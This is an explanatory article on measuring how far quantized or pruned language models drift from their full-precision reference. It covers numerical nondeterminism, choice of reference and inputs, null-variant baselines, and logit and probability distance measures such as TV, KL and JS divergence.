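# Measuring how far a compressed neural network departs from the original before deployment

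## Why a compressed network needs its own check

Model compression reduces the memory or computation a trained neural network needs, most often by storing its weights (the numbers that training adjusted) at lower precision or by deleting some of them. For large language models, it is usually one of the last steps before release. Ferrara argues in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026) that evaluations mostly come earlier, on the full-precision network, and that their results are then applied to the compressed copy. So people often use a different network from the one that was evaluated. The full-precision network, run in a stated way, is the *reference model*. A copy produced by compression is a *compressed variant*, and any measured difference between the outputs of the two on the same inputs is *drift*.

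People compress networks mainly to save memory. *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations* (Migdał, 2026) lists 55 GB for the 16-bit weights of Qwen3.8 27B, an open language model with about 27 billion weights, and 17 GB for a 4-bit version. The 4-bit version fits on a 24 GB consumer graphics card and leaves room for a context of about 64,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

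It is hard to measure how much real use runs on compressed copies, but their share of downloads has been growing. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, examined download logs from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. In a sample of 2,875 heavily downloaded models, those with rounded weights took 1.1% of downloads in 2023, 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, studied 66,909 models on the same site and found that rounded variants made up 31.1% of the less-liked models but only 14.7% of the most-liked tenth. The gap nearly vanished when they ranked models by downloads instead. They suggest that people treat a compressed release as the deployable form of a model they already know, so they download it without endorsing it separately. If they are right, the original keeps the reputation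 even when people use a copy.

Download counts also miss hosted services, which matter because few people can run the largest open models themselves. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a proposal for testing hosted models, cites Kimi K2, whose official guide lists 16 data-centre GPUs as the smallest deployment for long inputs, even with 8-bit weights. A hosting company's customer normally sees only the returned text and any metadata the company attaches, so the server may be running a compressed copy, an older checkpoint or a cheaper substitute without the customer knowing. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, now publishes a tool for checking other companies' deployments. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that releasing the weights was only half the job, because the company also had to make sure they ran correctly elsewhere.

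### From scores to text

For each input, the last layer of a network computes one raw score, or *logit*, for every possible output. In an image classifier the outputs are classes. In a language model they are all the tokens that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a reference model gives logits of 2.0 to "yes", 1.6 to "no" and 0.0 to "perhaps". Softmax converts these to probabilities of 55% for "yes" and 37% for "no". Suppose compression then changes the three logits to 1.8, 1.9 and 0.1. No logit has moved by more than 0.3, but the probability of "yes" has fallen to 44% and that of "no" has risen to 48%.

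How the software picks a token determines what the user notices. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most likely token, so a small shift in the probabilities changes the output only when a different token becomes the most likely, as it does here. *Sampling* draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so every shift changes the odds a little, even when the most likely token stays the same.

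Changing one token can also change every token after it, because a language model predicts each token from the text so far. *Same Request, Different Answer* (Patodiya, 2026) tests whether prefix caching can cause such changes. Many servers use this technique to reuse stored intermediate results when several requests begin with the same text, and operators treat it as harmless. Patodiya ran 80 multi-step tool-use episodes with the cache on and off, keeping the model, random seed and order of requests fixed. Turning the cache on changed the course of 36.2% of episodes with 16-bit weights and 75.0% with 4-bit weights. With the cache off, repeated runs matched bit for bit in all 800 episodes checked. Tiny numerical differences are therefore enough to change what an agent does, and in this workload they did so more often with 4-bit weights.

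### What compression does to the numbers

*Quantization* means storing each number with fewer bits. Take a group of 64 weights, find the smallest and the largest, say −0.30 and 0.45, and lay 16 evenly spaced values across that range, 0.05 apart. Each weight moves to the nearest of the 16. A weight of 0.12 becomes 0.10, and no weight in the group moves by more than 0.025. A 4-bit code is enough to record which of the 16 values a weight took. To turn codes back into weights, the software also needs the spacing (the scale) and the starting point (the offset), at 16 bits each per group. The average cost is then

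$$\frac{64 \times 4 + 16 + 16}{64} = 4.5 \text{ bits per weight.}$$

If a single weight in the group were 3.0, the same 16 values would have to cover the range from −0.30 to 3.0. The spacing between them would grow to 0.22, and the other 63 weights would be rounded much more coarsely. Small groups limit how many weights one outlier can affect, but they require storing more scales and offsets. This extra storage also explains why labels understate the number of bits per weight. Migdał's file sizes imply just under 5 bits per weight for the version labelled 4-bit.

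*Pruning* sets some weights to zero, typically those that a scoring rule ranks least important. *Layer removal* deletes whole layers, often late ones, and connects the remaining layers directly. *Cache quantization* rounds the intermediate results that a language model keeps in memory for tokens it has already processed, and leaves the weights unchanged.

All of these methods assume a full-precision original, but that assumption holds less often now. Together AI, which hosts open models, notes in its documentation that DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4 natively in 8-bit and 4-bit formats. For a model like that, the sensible reference is the released low-precision network, and "full precision" means the precision the developer intended it to run at.

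### Capability and distance

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *capability* measures, which assess how well a model performs, from *distance* measures, which compare a compressed model with the original.

The usual capability measures are accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, and perplexity, which grades how well a language model predicts a text of $N$ tokens:

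$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t)\right)$$

Here $p(x_t)$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and lower perplexity is better. Both measures are averages, so gains in one place can cancel losses in another. Four multiple-choice questions are enough to show it:

| Question | Correct answer | Reference | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|
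| 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | A | A | C |
| 3 | D | B | D |
| 4 | C | A | B |

Both models score 50%, but three of their four answers differ. The variant gets question 2 wrong and question 3 right, the reverse of the original, so the totals match. On question 4 it gives a different wrong answer, which doesn't affect accuracy. This pattern is common in practice. Dutta and colleagues found that accuracy mostly stayed within two points of the reference while up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong.

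Perplexity can also hide changes that cancel out. If a reference model gives the tokens of a two-token text probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and a variant gives them 0.25 and 0.4, the product is 0.1 in both cases and both models have a perplexity of 3.16. When Dutta and colleagues compared log-probabilities token by token, the quantized models' values looked like the reference's with symmetric noise added. Such noise averages out of perplexity, however large it is. They offer this as an analogy and don't claim that compression literally adds noise.

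Capability measures can still show whether a deployment performs worse than the original, which distance measures can't. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compares 103 hosted deployments of six open models with reference copies that the company runs itself, on tests of tool calling, scientific reasoning and recall from long texts. It found 24 deployments statistically below the reference. The causes it could identify were mostly caps on output length, reduced reasoning and mishandled tool calls. Rounding the weights mostly did no visible harm. All three deployments of GLM-5.3 Flash with 4-bit weights were statistically in line with the 8-bit reference, at 97.2% to 104.2% of its score. This is good evidence that 4-bit serving can preserve ability, but weak evidence that the responses are the same, because the index compares total scores and a deployment could match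 the reference's score while failing different questions.

Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model should behave like the original even if it is just as capable, because compression is meant to produce a drop-in replacement. They concede that accuracy alone might suffice where the intended use closely matches the benchmark. Some systems depend directly on matching behaviour. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, mentions stored outputs that must agree with the original's and regression tests that run across model versions. What developers concluded from evaluating the original also depends on it, though more loosely, because those conclusions apply to the compressed model only as far as the two behave alike.

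Distance can also mean several things. Felicio separates how far the probabilities moved, how many token choices changed as a result, and how many final answers changed after those choices affected the rest of the generated text. In the "yes" and "no" example above, the probabilities had been moving for a while before the choice changed. A longer response can reach the same final answer through different text, so many token choices can change without changing the answer.

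### Where the idea came from

Researchers were comparing models with each other, and not only with an answer key, before large language models existed. In *Launch and Iterate* (2016), Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues studied a problem with product updates at Google. Each retrained classifier was slightly better on average but also changed many predictions for no benefit, which disoriented users and disrupted downstream software. They defined *churn* as the expected share of inputs on which two classifiers disagree. If one classifier is 90% accurate and its successor 91%, churn can range from 1%, when the successor only fixes mistakes, to 19%, when the two never err on the same input.

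By the same arithmetic, any two models with error rates $e_A$ and $e_B$ disagree on at least $|e_A - e_B|$ of inputs and at most $e_A + e_B$ (or 100%, if that is smaller). Two models at 95% accuracy can therefore disagree on at most 10% of inputs, but two at 60% can disagree on as many as 80%. This makes equal accuracy least reassuring on hard tasks, where error rates are high. Measuring churn also doesn't require correct answers, so a team can do it on unlabelled real traffic.

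*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) examined which classes and images are most affected by pruning. They trained 30 image classifiers at each level of pruning and compared each group with 30 unpruned ones on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Removing half of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.68% to 75.87%, but accuracy on 170 of the classes shifted by significantly more or less than the average did. At 90% pruning, this was true of 637 classes. The losses were more concentrated than the gains. Images whose most common predicted label changed under pruning also tended to be hard to classify. In a study with 85 participants, 43.55% of these images were marked as needing a fine distinction between similar classes, compared with 8.9% of other images.

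Some of this is noise. A test at the 5% level on 1,000 classes should flag about 50 by chance, and it flagged 58 for networks rounded to 16 bits, which lost almost no accuracy. The number of images with a changed label was also similar for 16-bit rounding (2,019) and 50% pruning (2,193). The uneven damage from heavy pruning is well above this noise level. At mild settings, much of the apparent effect probably comes from comparing separately trained groups of networks. Comparing a single network with its own compressed copy avoids this problem.

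That direct comparison is what Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, set up for BERT, an earlier language model that developers mostly used for classification. Their *label loyalty* is the share of inputs on which the variant gives the same label as the reference, or one minus churn. Their *probability loyalty* is one minus the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric and bounded measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. On a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, three of the variants had nearly the same accuracy:

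| Variant | Accuracy (%) | Label loyalty | Probability loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantization after training | 80.7 | 89.6 | 80.8 |
| Pruned attention heads | 80.9 | 87.8 | 85.5 |
| Six-layer copy trained to imitate the reference | 81.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |

The quantized variant matched the reference's labels most often but its probabilities least closely, so even the two distance measures rank these variants differently. The imitation-trained copy had an advantage on probabilities because it was trained to match them. Xu and colleagues care about the probabilities because other software acts on them. For example, software may stop a computation early once the model's confidence is high enough, and a rule tuned on the reference may misfire on the variant.

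### How much changed, and is it less safe?

Xu and colleagues hoped that a loyal variant would be less likely to pick up new biases. They also warned in their ethics statement that loyalty does not directly indicate how biased a variant is, and that both the variant and the reference need separate evaluation. A check on a compressed network therefore needs to establish both how much its behaviour changed and whether the change made it less safe.

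How far a compressed network has drifted from the original is a poor guide to how safe it is, and vice versa. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test prompts ask for help with something dangerous, and the original refuses all 100. A compressed network that complies with 20 of them and otherwise behaves identically has changed its behaviour on only 0.2% of prompts, but it now helps with a fifth of the dangerous requests. One that rewords half of its harmless answers has drifted much further and may be just as safe as the original. If the original is unsafe, a compressed network with no drift is equally unsafe.

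Drift can even be helpful. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, the quantized variant had the lowest probability loyalty of the methods compared, but it was also by far the hardest to fool. Under an attack that swaps words in the input to cause mistakes, it kept 40.2% accuracy, against 8.1% for the reference. The gain disappeared after a further round of fine-tuning, which reduced accuracy to 7.1%. By contrast, Hooker and colleagues found that pruning made image classifiers more sensitive to blur, noise and other corruptions.

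An evaluator can measure change by running both models on a set of inputs, without deciding which response is better. But to measure safety, the evaluator needs inputs on which a bad response would matter and a judgement about what counts as bad.

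## Choosing the reference, the inputs and a baseline for noise

Before measuring drift, an evaluator has to decide how to run the reference and which text to give both networks, and find out how much the outputs vary under changes that shouldn't matter. A network's outputs depend not only on its weights but also on the software and hardware that run it, which sometimes affect the outputs as much as compression does.

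### The same weights give different outputs

Computers round most of the numbers they work with. The 32-bit format FP32 keeps 23 binary digits after the leading one, FP16 keeps 10 and BF16 keeps 7. Language models usually run in BF16, which covers the same range as FP32 in half the memory.

Because of rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, where the next number above 1.0 is 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1.0 then rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first rounds down to 1.0, and adding 0.0027 to that rounds down to 1.0 again. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into parts and adds them in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the *batch*, the group of requests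 it processes together. The same weights can therefore produce slightly different logits for the same prompt.

*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (Wu and Xu, 2026) measures how much each part of the setup matters. Wu and Xu gave the open chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, and recorded the logits for the first token of each reply. The table compares pairs of runs that differ in one respect. The logit column shows the largest change in any of the 152,064 logits, averaged over prompts. Total variation (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions, and ranges from 0 to 1.

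| What changed | Mean largest logit change | Mean TV | Prompts with a new top token (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager or fused attention, in FP32 | 0.00006 | 0.000003 | 0 |
| FP32 to FP16 | 0.033 | 0.0012 | 3 |
| FP32 to BF16 | 0.257 | 0.0101 | 9 |
| Engine, in BF16 | 0.277 | 0.0116 | 5 |
| Batch of 1 to batch of 50, in BF16 | 0.278 | 0.0110 | 5 |
| BF16 weights to 8-bit FP8 weights | 0.991 | 0.0365 | 18 |
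| Eager or fused attention, in BF16 | 2.08 | 0.0718 | 40 |

Going from FP32 to BF16 moved the logits about eight times as far as going from FP32 to FP16, as expected, since BF16 has three fewer binary digits of precision. Switching the *engine*, the program that runs the network, between Hugging Face's Transformers library and vLLM, which is built for serving many users, moved the logits about as far as going from FP32 to BF16. So did changing only the batch size.

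The largest effect came from attention, the step in which a language model combines information from earlier tokens. "Eager" code rounds a large intermediate result to BF16, while "fused" code keeps it at higher precision. Switching between the two changed more top tokens than rounding all the main weight matrices to 8 bits did. If an evaluator ran the reference with eager attention and an FP8 variant with fused attention, most of the measured drift would probably come from the attention code. *Refinement Symmetry in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) reports the same pattern outside text-only models, where switching the attention path left the FP32 logits identical on eight test clips but changed the BF16 logits on all eight.

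The token counts are too small to rank the milder changes, because 5 and 9 out of 500 could reflect the same underlying rate. Wu and Xu also tested only one model and one type of GPU, on short prompts, and simulated FP8 by rounding the weights and computing in BF16.

### Attributing drift to a source

A deployed variant often differs from the reference in several ways at once. To separate them, an evaluator can run intermediate versions that each change one more thing. With one intermediate run, the logits $z$ satisfy

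$$z_{\text{variant}} - z_{\text{reference}} = (z_{\text{variant}} - z_{\text{intermediate}}) + (z_{\text{intermediate}} - z_{\text{reference}}).$$

The sizes of successive differences don't add up to the size of the total difference, even though the differences themselves add up exactly. In Wu and Xu's measurements, going from FP32 to BF16 moved the logits by 0.257, and then changing the engine moved them by 0.277. The final run was 0.264 from the FP32 reference because the second change partly cancelled the first. The drift therefore can't be attributed half to precision and half to the engine. The size of each step also depends on the order of the changes, so Wu and Xu measured each change on its own as well.

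Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, test whether numerical settings alter decisions about people, such as whom a hospital flags for extra care. They attribute changed decisions to the arithmetic only when the stored weights are identical byte for byte and nothing else changes. When a setting may also change the weights or the engine, they attribute the result to the configuration as a whole.

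### Fixing the reference

The right precision for the reference depends on the question. To find out whether an earlier evaluation still applies, an evaluator should run the reference as it ran in that evaluation, which often means BF16. To isolate the effect of compression, FP32 is better because it adds very little noise. In Zhang and Chu's tests, FP32 gave the same answer as 64-bit arithmetic on all 204,204 decisions by a language model with 4 billion weights, on each of three GPUs. FP32 needs twice the memory of BF16. LayerCast, a compromise from Yuan and colleagues, uses 34% less memory than full FP32 by storing the weights in BF16 and converting each one to FP32 just before use.

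A setting labelled FP32 may not use FP32 arithmetic. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that modern NVIDIA GPUs typically run FP32 matrix multiplications in a format called TF32, which keeps only 10 binary digits of precision in each input, unless the user turns it off. The switch for this in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, doesn't affect every routine. Zhang and Chu check for TF32 by multiplying test matrices and comparing the product with a 64-bit result, since TF32's error is more than 100 times that of true FP32. TF32 changed 41 of the language model's decisions on one GPU and 39 on another, and their overlap figure implies that only about 22 of these were the same on both. So a description of the reference needs to include the GPU as well as the number format.

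The variant should run on the same engine, attention code, batch size and hardware as the reference. For example, Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compares each variant built for llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers, with a BF16 copy run in the same program. If the production engine differs from the reference's, also running the uncompressed network on the production engine shows how much drift comes from switching engines.

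Researchers often simulate compression by rounding the weights and then running the ordinary software. The simulation can be accurate. Felicio found that a 4-bit model running on production code chose a different top token from its simulation at only 0.20% of 1,024 positions, about as often as two routines running the uncompressed model differed from each other. But simulation can miss failures in the production code. In another of Felicio's tests, the real FP8 code produced infinite or undefined logits in 10 of 12 runs.

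Both models must also receive the same input. A chat model expects a *chat template*, which wraps each message in markers that show who is speaking. The template for Llama 3.2 also inserts the date. Cooper and colleagues found that when a comparison ran across two calendar days, up to 37.6% of prompts produced different outputs. None would have differed if the date had stayed the same. Kaya avoids such problems by fixing the date and sending the same token numbers to both programs instead of letting each one process the text.

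The last check is to run the reference twice. In *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), a BF16 reference reproduced its logits exactly at only 30% of positions. The average KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between its runs was about two thirds of that between BF16 and FP32. PyTorch's deterministic mode didn't fix this. The cause was one NVIDIA attention routine, and turning it off made every position match without slowing the model down.

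Exact repetition is harder on a shared server. Willison (2025) quotes a post from Thinking Machines, an AI company, which argues that hosted models give varying results mainly because the number of simultaneous users changes the batch size. According to Cooper and colleagues, Thinking Machines' routines make results independent of batch size but slow matrix multiplication by about 20%. *BlockLock* (2026) does the same by fixing the shape of the batch. Cooper and colleagues' own routines give identical results for the network's linear layers across three generations of NVIDIA GPU. These tools make it easier to isolate the effect of compression, but users will still see the extra variation if the production server doesn't use them.

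### Exact ties in BF16

Rounding to BF16 can also make two different logits equal. The gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers grows with their size, from 0.0625 between 8 and 16 to 0.125 between 16 and 32 and 0.25 between 32 and 64. Suppose two tokens should have logits of 20.05 and 20.03. BF16 stores both as 20.0, so the software has to break the tie by an arbitrary rule, such as taking the token with the lower number. If compression then moves the second logit to 20.07, BF16 stores it as 20.125, and that token now has the higher logit. Rounding has turned a change of 0.04 into one of 0.125, and whether it counts as a changed decision depends on the tie-breaking rule.

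Felicio found exact ties for the highest logit at 0.15% to 6.21% of generation steps, with a median of 1.16%. Under the mildest compression, these ties accounted for most of the changed tokens. The remedy is to compute the output layer, which produces the logits, in FP32 for both models. This keeps logits such as 20.05 and 20.03 distinct, and the rest of the network can still run in BF16.

Recomputing the output layer in FP32 removes the coarse rounding of the logits but not the errors from earlier layers. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared BF16 and FP16 outputs from TinyLlama, a small language model, on 100 maths problems. The outputs differed on 59 problems, and in 30 of those the top two tokens were tied in BF16 where the texts first diverged. Recomputing the output layer in FP32 whenever the top two logits were within 0.001 of each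 other raised the share of identical outputs from 41% to 63%. The benefit disappeared at a batch size of 8 and was only one percentage point when every layer used FP8.

An FP32 output layer is better for studying compression. But if the product will use BF16 logits, its users will experience the resulting ties, so a test of the deployed system should include them.

### Fixed text or free generation

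In *teacher forcing*, both models receive the same fixed text and, at each position, assign probabilities to the next token. The next token they receive always comes from the fixed text, whatever they predict, so the models can be compared fairly at every position. A few hundred texts provide many thousands of these comparisons. Felicio uses this method, usually with text that the uncompressed model generated by greedy decoding.

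In *free generation*, each model continues from its own output, as it would once deployed. After the two texts differ, a position-by-position comparison no longer measures the effect of compression alone. If one reply begins "Yes" and the other "In most cases", even identical networks would predict different next words.

Free generation shows how small changes build up. If each token had an independent 1% chance of changing, only $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%, of 200-token replies would stay identical. This is a rough guide, because in practice the changes cluster. Of the 59 TinyLlama outputs that differed in Du and colleagues' comparison, 24 also differed in length, by up to 236 tokens.

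Across several models and tasks, Du and colleagues found that 49% to 100% of outputs differed between BF16 and FP16. The upper end may not be typical. It includes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for which they report that outputs differed from the first token on every prompt. Wu and Xu tested the same model on 500 prompts and found that, relative to FP32, FP16 changed the first token on 3 and BF16 on 9, so the two formats can have disagreed with each other on at most 12. Du and colleagues suspect that the model's training in BF16 contributed to their result. The two studies also used different prompts and setups, and numbers too large for FP16's narrower range could cause this kind of failure.

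Two versions of a model can reach the same outcome far more often than they produce the same text. When Du and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on programming problems in BF16 and FP16, only 26.2% of the outputs matched token for token, but for 97.6% of problems the two programs either both passed the tests or both failed. Evaluations of freely generated text should therefore compare outcomes, such as the final answer or whether the model refused.

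Teacher forcing returns the variant to the fixed text after every token, so it would not show whether the variant gets stuck repeating itself. Free generation would show the repetition, but not how many separate decisions compression changed. An evaluator needs teacher forcing to measure logits, probabilities and single tokens, and free generation to measure complete answers and behaviour.

### Choosing the text and the slices

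The text used for testing affects how much drift an evaluator finds. In worked maths solutions, the model predicts most tokens with near certainty and a few uncertain ones account for most of the drift, while the uncertainty in encyclopaedia text is more spread out. Felicio tested five collections of text, covering maths, exam questions and encyclopaedia articles, and recommends reporting results separately for each. The text should also resemble what the deployed model will handle.

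Text generated by the reference model needs to be checked for repetition. In a trial run, Felicio asked chat models to continue raw text without the chat template, and many repeated themselves in loops. At least 99% of the sequences from Google's Gemma models repeated more than half of their four-token phrases. Felicio discarded that text and now rejects any collection in which more than 10% of sequences loop.

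The test text must also be separate from the text used to tune the compression. Some quantization methods run sample text, called calibration data, through the network to decide how to round each weight. A variant tested on the same text would score better because it was fitted to that sample. Felicio tuned several variants on text from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles that also supplied some of the test text. Retuning them on general web text raised their KL divergence on the Wikipedia tests by a median of 8%.

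Tuning a variant on text similar to the test text can lower its measured divergence, even when the two sets don't overlap. Tuning the variants on Python files lowered their KL divergence on separate Python problems by a median of 28%. Programmers would benefit from that improvement, but a test on code alone would overstate how well the variants preserve other behaviour.

The same separation applies to prompts used to look for problems. Kaya explored 200 jailbreak prompts, which try to talk a model out of refusing, and then tested the findings on 400 new ones, where one apparent change in Qwen3-4B shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

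An average over all inputs can hide changes concentrated in a few of them, so an evaluator should also check *slices*, subsets of inputs worth examining separately. Wu and Xu's slices were 129 questions on high-stakes subjects such as health and law, the 79 longest prompts, and 62 prompts with a small *margin*, the gap between the reference's two highest logits. With BF16 in Transformers, the top token changed on 1.8% of all prompts but on 14.5% of the low-margin ones. In their five FP16 and BF16 runs with fused attention, every change was among the 39 prompts with margins below 0.25.

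An evaluator should define the slices from the prompts and the reference before looking at the variant's results. Otherwise it's easy to pick a group that changed by chance. Small slices also give coarse percentages. In a slice of 62 prompts, a single changed token adds 1.6 percentage points.

### Reading drift against a null variant

Changing only the batch size changed the top token of Wu and Xu's model on 5 of 500 prompts. If a 4-bit copy changed it on 6, that would not be evidence that rounding the weights had any effect. To learn how much drift to expect from noise, an evaluator can measure a *null variant*, which is the original model with a change that shouldn't matter, such as a different batch size or 8-bit weights. The evaluator should then compare the compressed model's drift with the null variant's, using the same reference, prompts and measure for both.

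For example, the FP8 model's mean TV from the FP32 reference was 0.036, while the BF16 model with unrounded weights had a mean TV of 0.010. The drift with FP8 weights was well above that from BF16 arithmetic alone. However, subtracting one figure from the other doesn't give the difference between the two models. FP8 changed 22 top tokens relative to FP32 and BF16 changed 9, a difference of 13, but comparing the FP8 and BF16 models directly gives 18 changes. An evaluator should report both figures and, where possible, the direct comparison.

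Random noise adds to a count of changed answers but tends to cancel out in an overall rate such as accuracy. In Du and colleagues' tests, 9 of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's 100 maths answers were right only in BF16 and 10 were right only in FP16, so 19 answers changed but accuracy moved by one point. Kaya saw the same pattern in safety tests, where 8-bit copies changed the judged label on 3% to 10% of prompts without a significant change in the overall rate.

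Noise also depends on the model. Only 2% of answers changed between right and wrong for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which was much more accurate on those problems. The noise level varies between slices too, as the low-margin prompts show, so each model and slice needs its own null measurement.

Rerunning the original model with a different batch size gives a clean baseline for noise because the weights stay the same. An 8-bit copy instead shows how the model responds to a very small change in its weights. But the 8-bit copy is also compressed, and if it were damaged, it would make a damaged 4-bit copy look normal. Kaya therefore first checked that the 8-bit copies assigned almost the same probability as the originals to a set of harmless replies.

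One null run may not show the full range of the noise. Yuan and colleagues ran the same models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes out long reasoning before it answers. Its accuracy on a 30-problem maths contest had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. A BF16 comparison on that contest could not show whether a five-point drop came from compression. Yuan and colleagues recommend using FP32 when an evaluation relies on a single greedy run. Otherwise, they recommend averaging many sampled runs and reporting error bars.

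## Measuring how far logits and probabilities move

Comparing logits and probabilities is the most sensitive way to measure drift, because it detects changes even when both models choose the same token.

### Differences in logits

Subtracting the reference's logits from the variant's gives the *logit difference*, $\varepsilon$. In the earlier example, the reference gave logits of 2.0 to "yes", 1.6 to "no" and 0.0 to "perhaps". If a variant gives 1.7, 1.8 and 0.0, then

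$$\varepsilon = (-0.3,\ +0.2,\ 0.0).$$

The largest entry, ignoring signs, is 0.3. The *span* is the largest entry minus the smallest, here 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5.

The span is usually the better summary because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. It multiplies every $e^{z_i}$ in the softmax formula by the same factor, which cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. The variant in the earlier example had logits of 1.8, 1.9 and 0.1, each 0.1 higher than the ones here, and its probabilities were the same. If a variant's logits were all 10 higher, the largest entry would be 10.2, but the span would still be 0.5.

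### Differences in probabilities

Softmax turns the two sets of logits into these probabilities:

| Token | Reference, $p$ | Variant, $q$ | $q - p$ | $p \ln(p/q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.554 | 0.437 | −0.117 | 0.131 |
| no | 0.371 | 0.483 | +0.112 | −0.098 |
| perhaps | 0.075 | 0.080 | +0.005 | −0.005 |

As a formula, total variation (TV) is

$$\text{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

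Here TV is about 0.117, the amount of probability that moved from "yes" to the other two tokens. TV is also the largest change in the probability of any group of tokens. If ten tokens could each begin a refusal, their combined probability can't have changed by more than the TV. Felicio notes that if both models sample their next token, with the random draws coordinated so that the tokens match as often as possible, the tokens still differ with a probability equal to the TV.

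The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, weighted by the reference:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The last column of the table adds up to about 0.029. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. KL is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit.

Swapping $p$ and $q$ generally gives a different KL. Evaluators usually compute the KL from reference to variant because they want to know how well the variant predicts text the reference would generate. On text sampled from the reference, the variant's average log-loss exceeds the reference's by this KL. A KL of 0.029 at every token would multiply perplexity by $e^{0.029}$, an increase of about 3%.

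The direction of KL also determines which errors it penalizes most. Athmaram, Ma and Rao (2026) explain in *TempQuant*, a method for adjusting how people sample from quantized models, that KL from reference to variant, the usual direction, is large when the variant gives little probability to a token the reference considers likely. In the other direction, KL is large when the variant puts probability where the reference does not. If a token falls from 10% to 0.1% and the remaining tokens share the difference in proportion to their probabilities, KL in the usual direction is 0.37. If the token instead rises from 0.1% to 10%, it is only 0.10, although TV is 0.099 in both cases. The usual direction therefore gives less weight to behaviour the variant has gained than to behaviour it has lost, which is a drawback if the worry is that compression has made some bad output more likely.

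The *Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence* treats the two models equally. It compares each distribution with their average, $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\text{JS}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \frac{1}{2}\text{KL}(q \,\|\, m)$$

The JS divergence for the example is 0.0072 nats, or 0.0103 bits using base-2 logarithms, which keep it between 0 and 1. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses TV and JS to compare quantized models because both are symmetric and bounded, whereas mismatches on very unlikely tokens can dominate KL. It mainly reports TV because TV is easier to interpret. According to Felicio, TV is also more convenient for estimating token flips, because it converts to them at a ratio near one, while KL's conversion factor depends on the text.

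TV grows roughly in proportion to the logit difference, while KL and JS grow roughly with its square. In the tests by Wu and Xu, BF16 had about eight times the mean TV of FP16, but 50 to 70 times the mean KL. Small KL values are therefore easy to underestimate. TV is at most $\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$ (Pinsker's inequality), so a mean KL of 0.03 is compatible with a mean TV of up to 0.12.

All these figures depend on the sampling temperature $T$, which divides the logits before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the example's TV rises from 0.117 to 0.238. A comparison at temperature 1 describes the model's raw predictions, but Athmaram and colleagues compare the distributions that users sample from, after applying both temperature and *top-p*, which discards the least likely tokens. If the variant discards a token that the reference keeps, KL is infinite. Athmaram and colleagues keep it finite by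 mixing a uniform distribution into both distributions with a weight of 0.0001.

### From a logit difference to a limit on drift

Wu and Xu prove that the span $s$ of the logit difference limits how far the probabilities can move:

$$\text{TV} \le \frac{s}{4T}, \qquad \text{KL} \le \frac{s^2}{8T^2}$$

For the example at temperature 1, the limits are 0.125 and 0.031, just above the actual values of 0.117 and 0.029.

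To see why they hold at temperature 1, imagine moving the logits from the reference's values to the variant's in a straight line. At every point on the way, the probability of token $i$ changes at the rate

$$p_i\,(\varepsilon_i - \bar\varepsilon),$$

where $\bar\varepsilon$ is the average of the logit differences, weighted by the current probabilities. A token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than average. TV therefore grows no faster than half the average distance between $\varepsilon_i$ and $\bar\varepsilon$. Numbers that all lie within an interval of width $s$ are on average at most $s/2$ from their mean, so TV can't exceed $s/4$ by the end of the path.

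The argument for KL uses the variance of $\varepsilon$ instead. With $t$ running from 0 at the reference to 1 at the variant,

$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 (1-t)\,\text{Var}_t(\varepsilon)\,dt.$$

Numbers within an interval of width $s$ have variance at most $s^2/4$, and the weights $(1-t)$ integrate to one half, so the bound is $s^2/8$.

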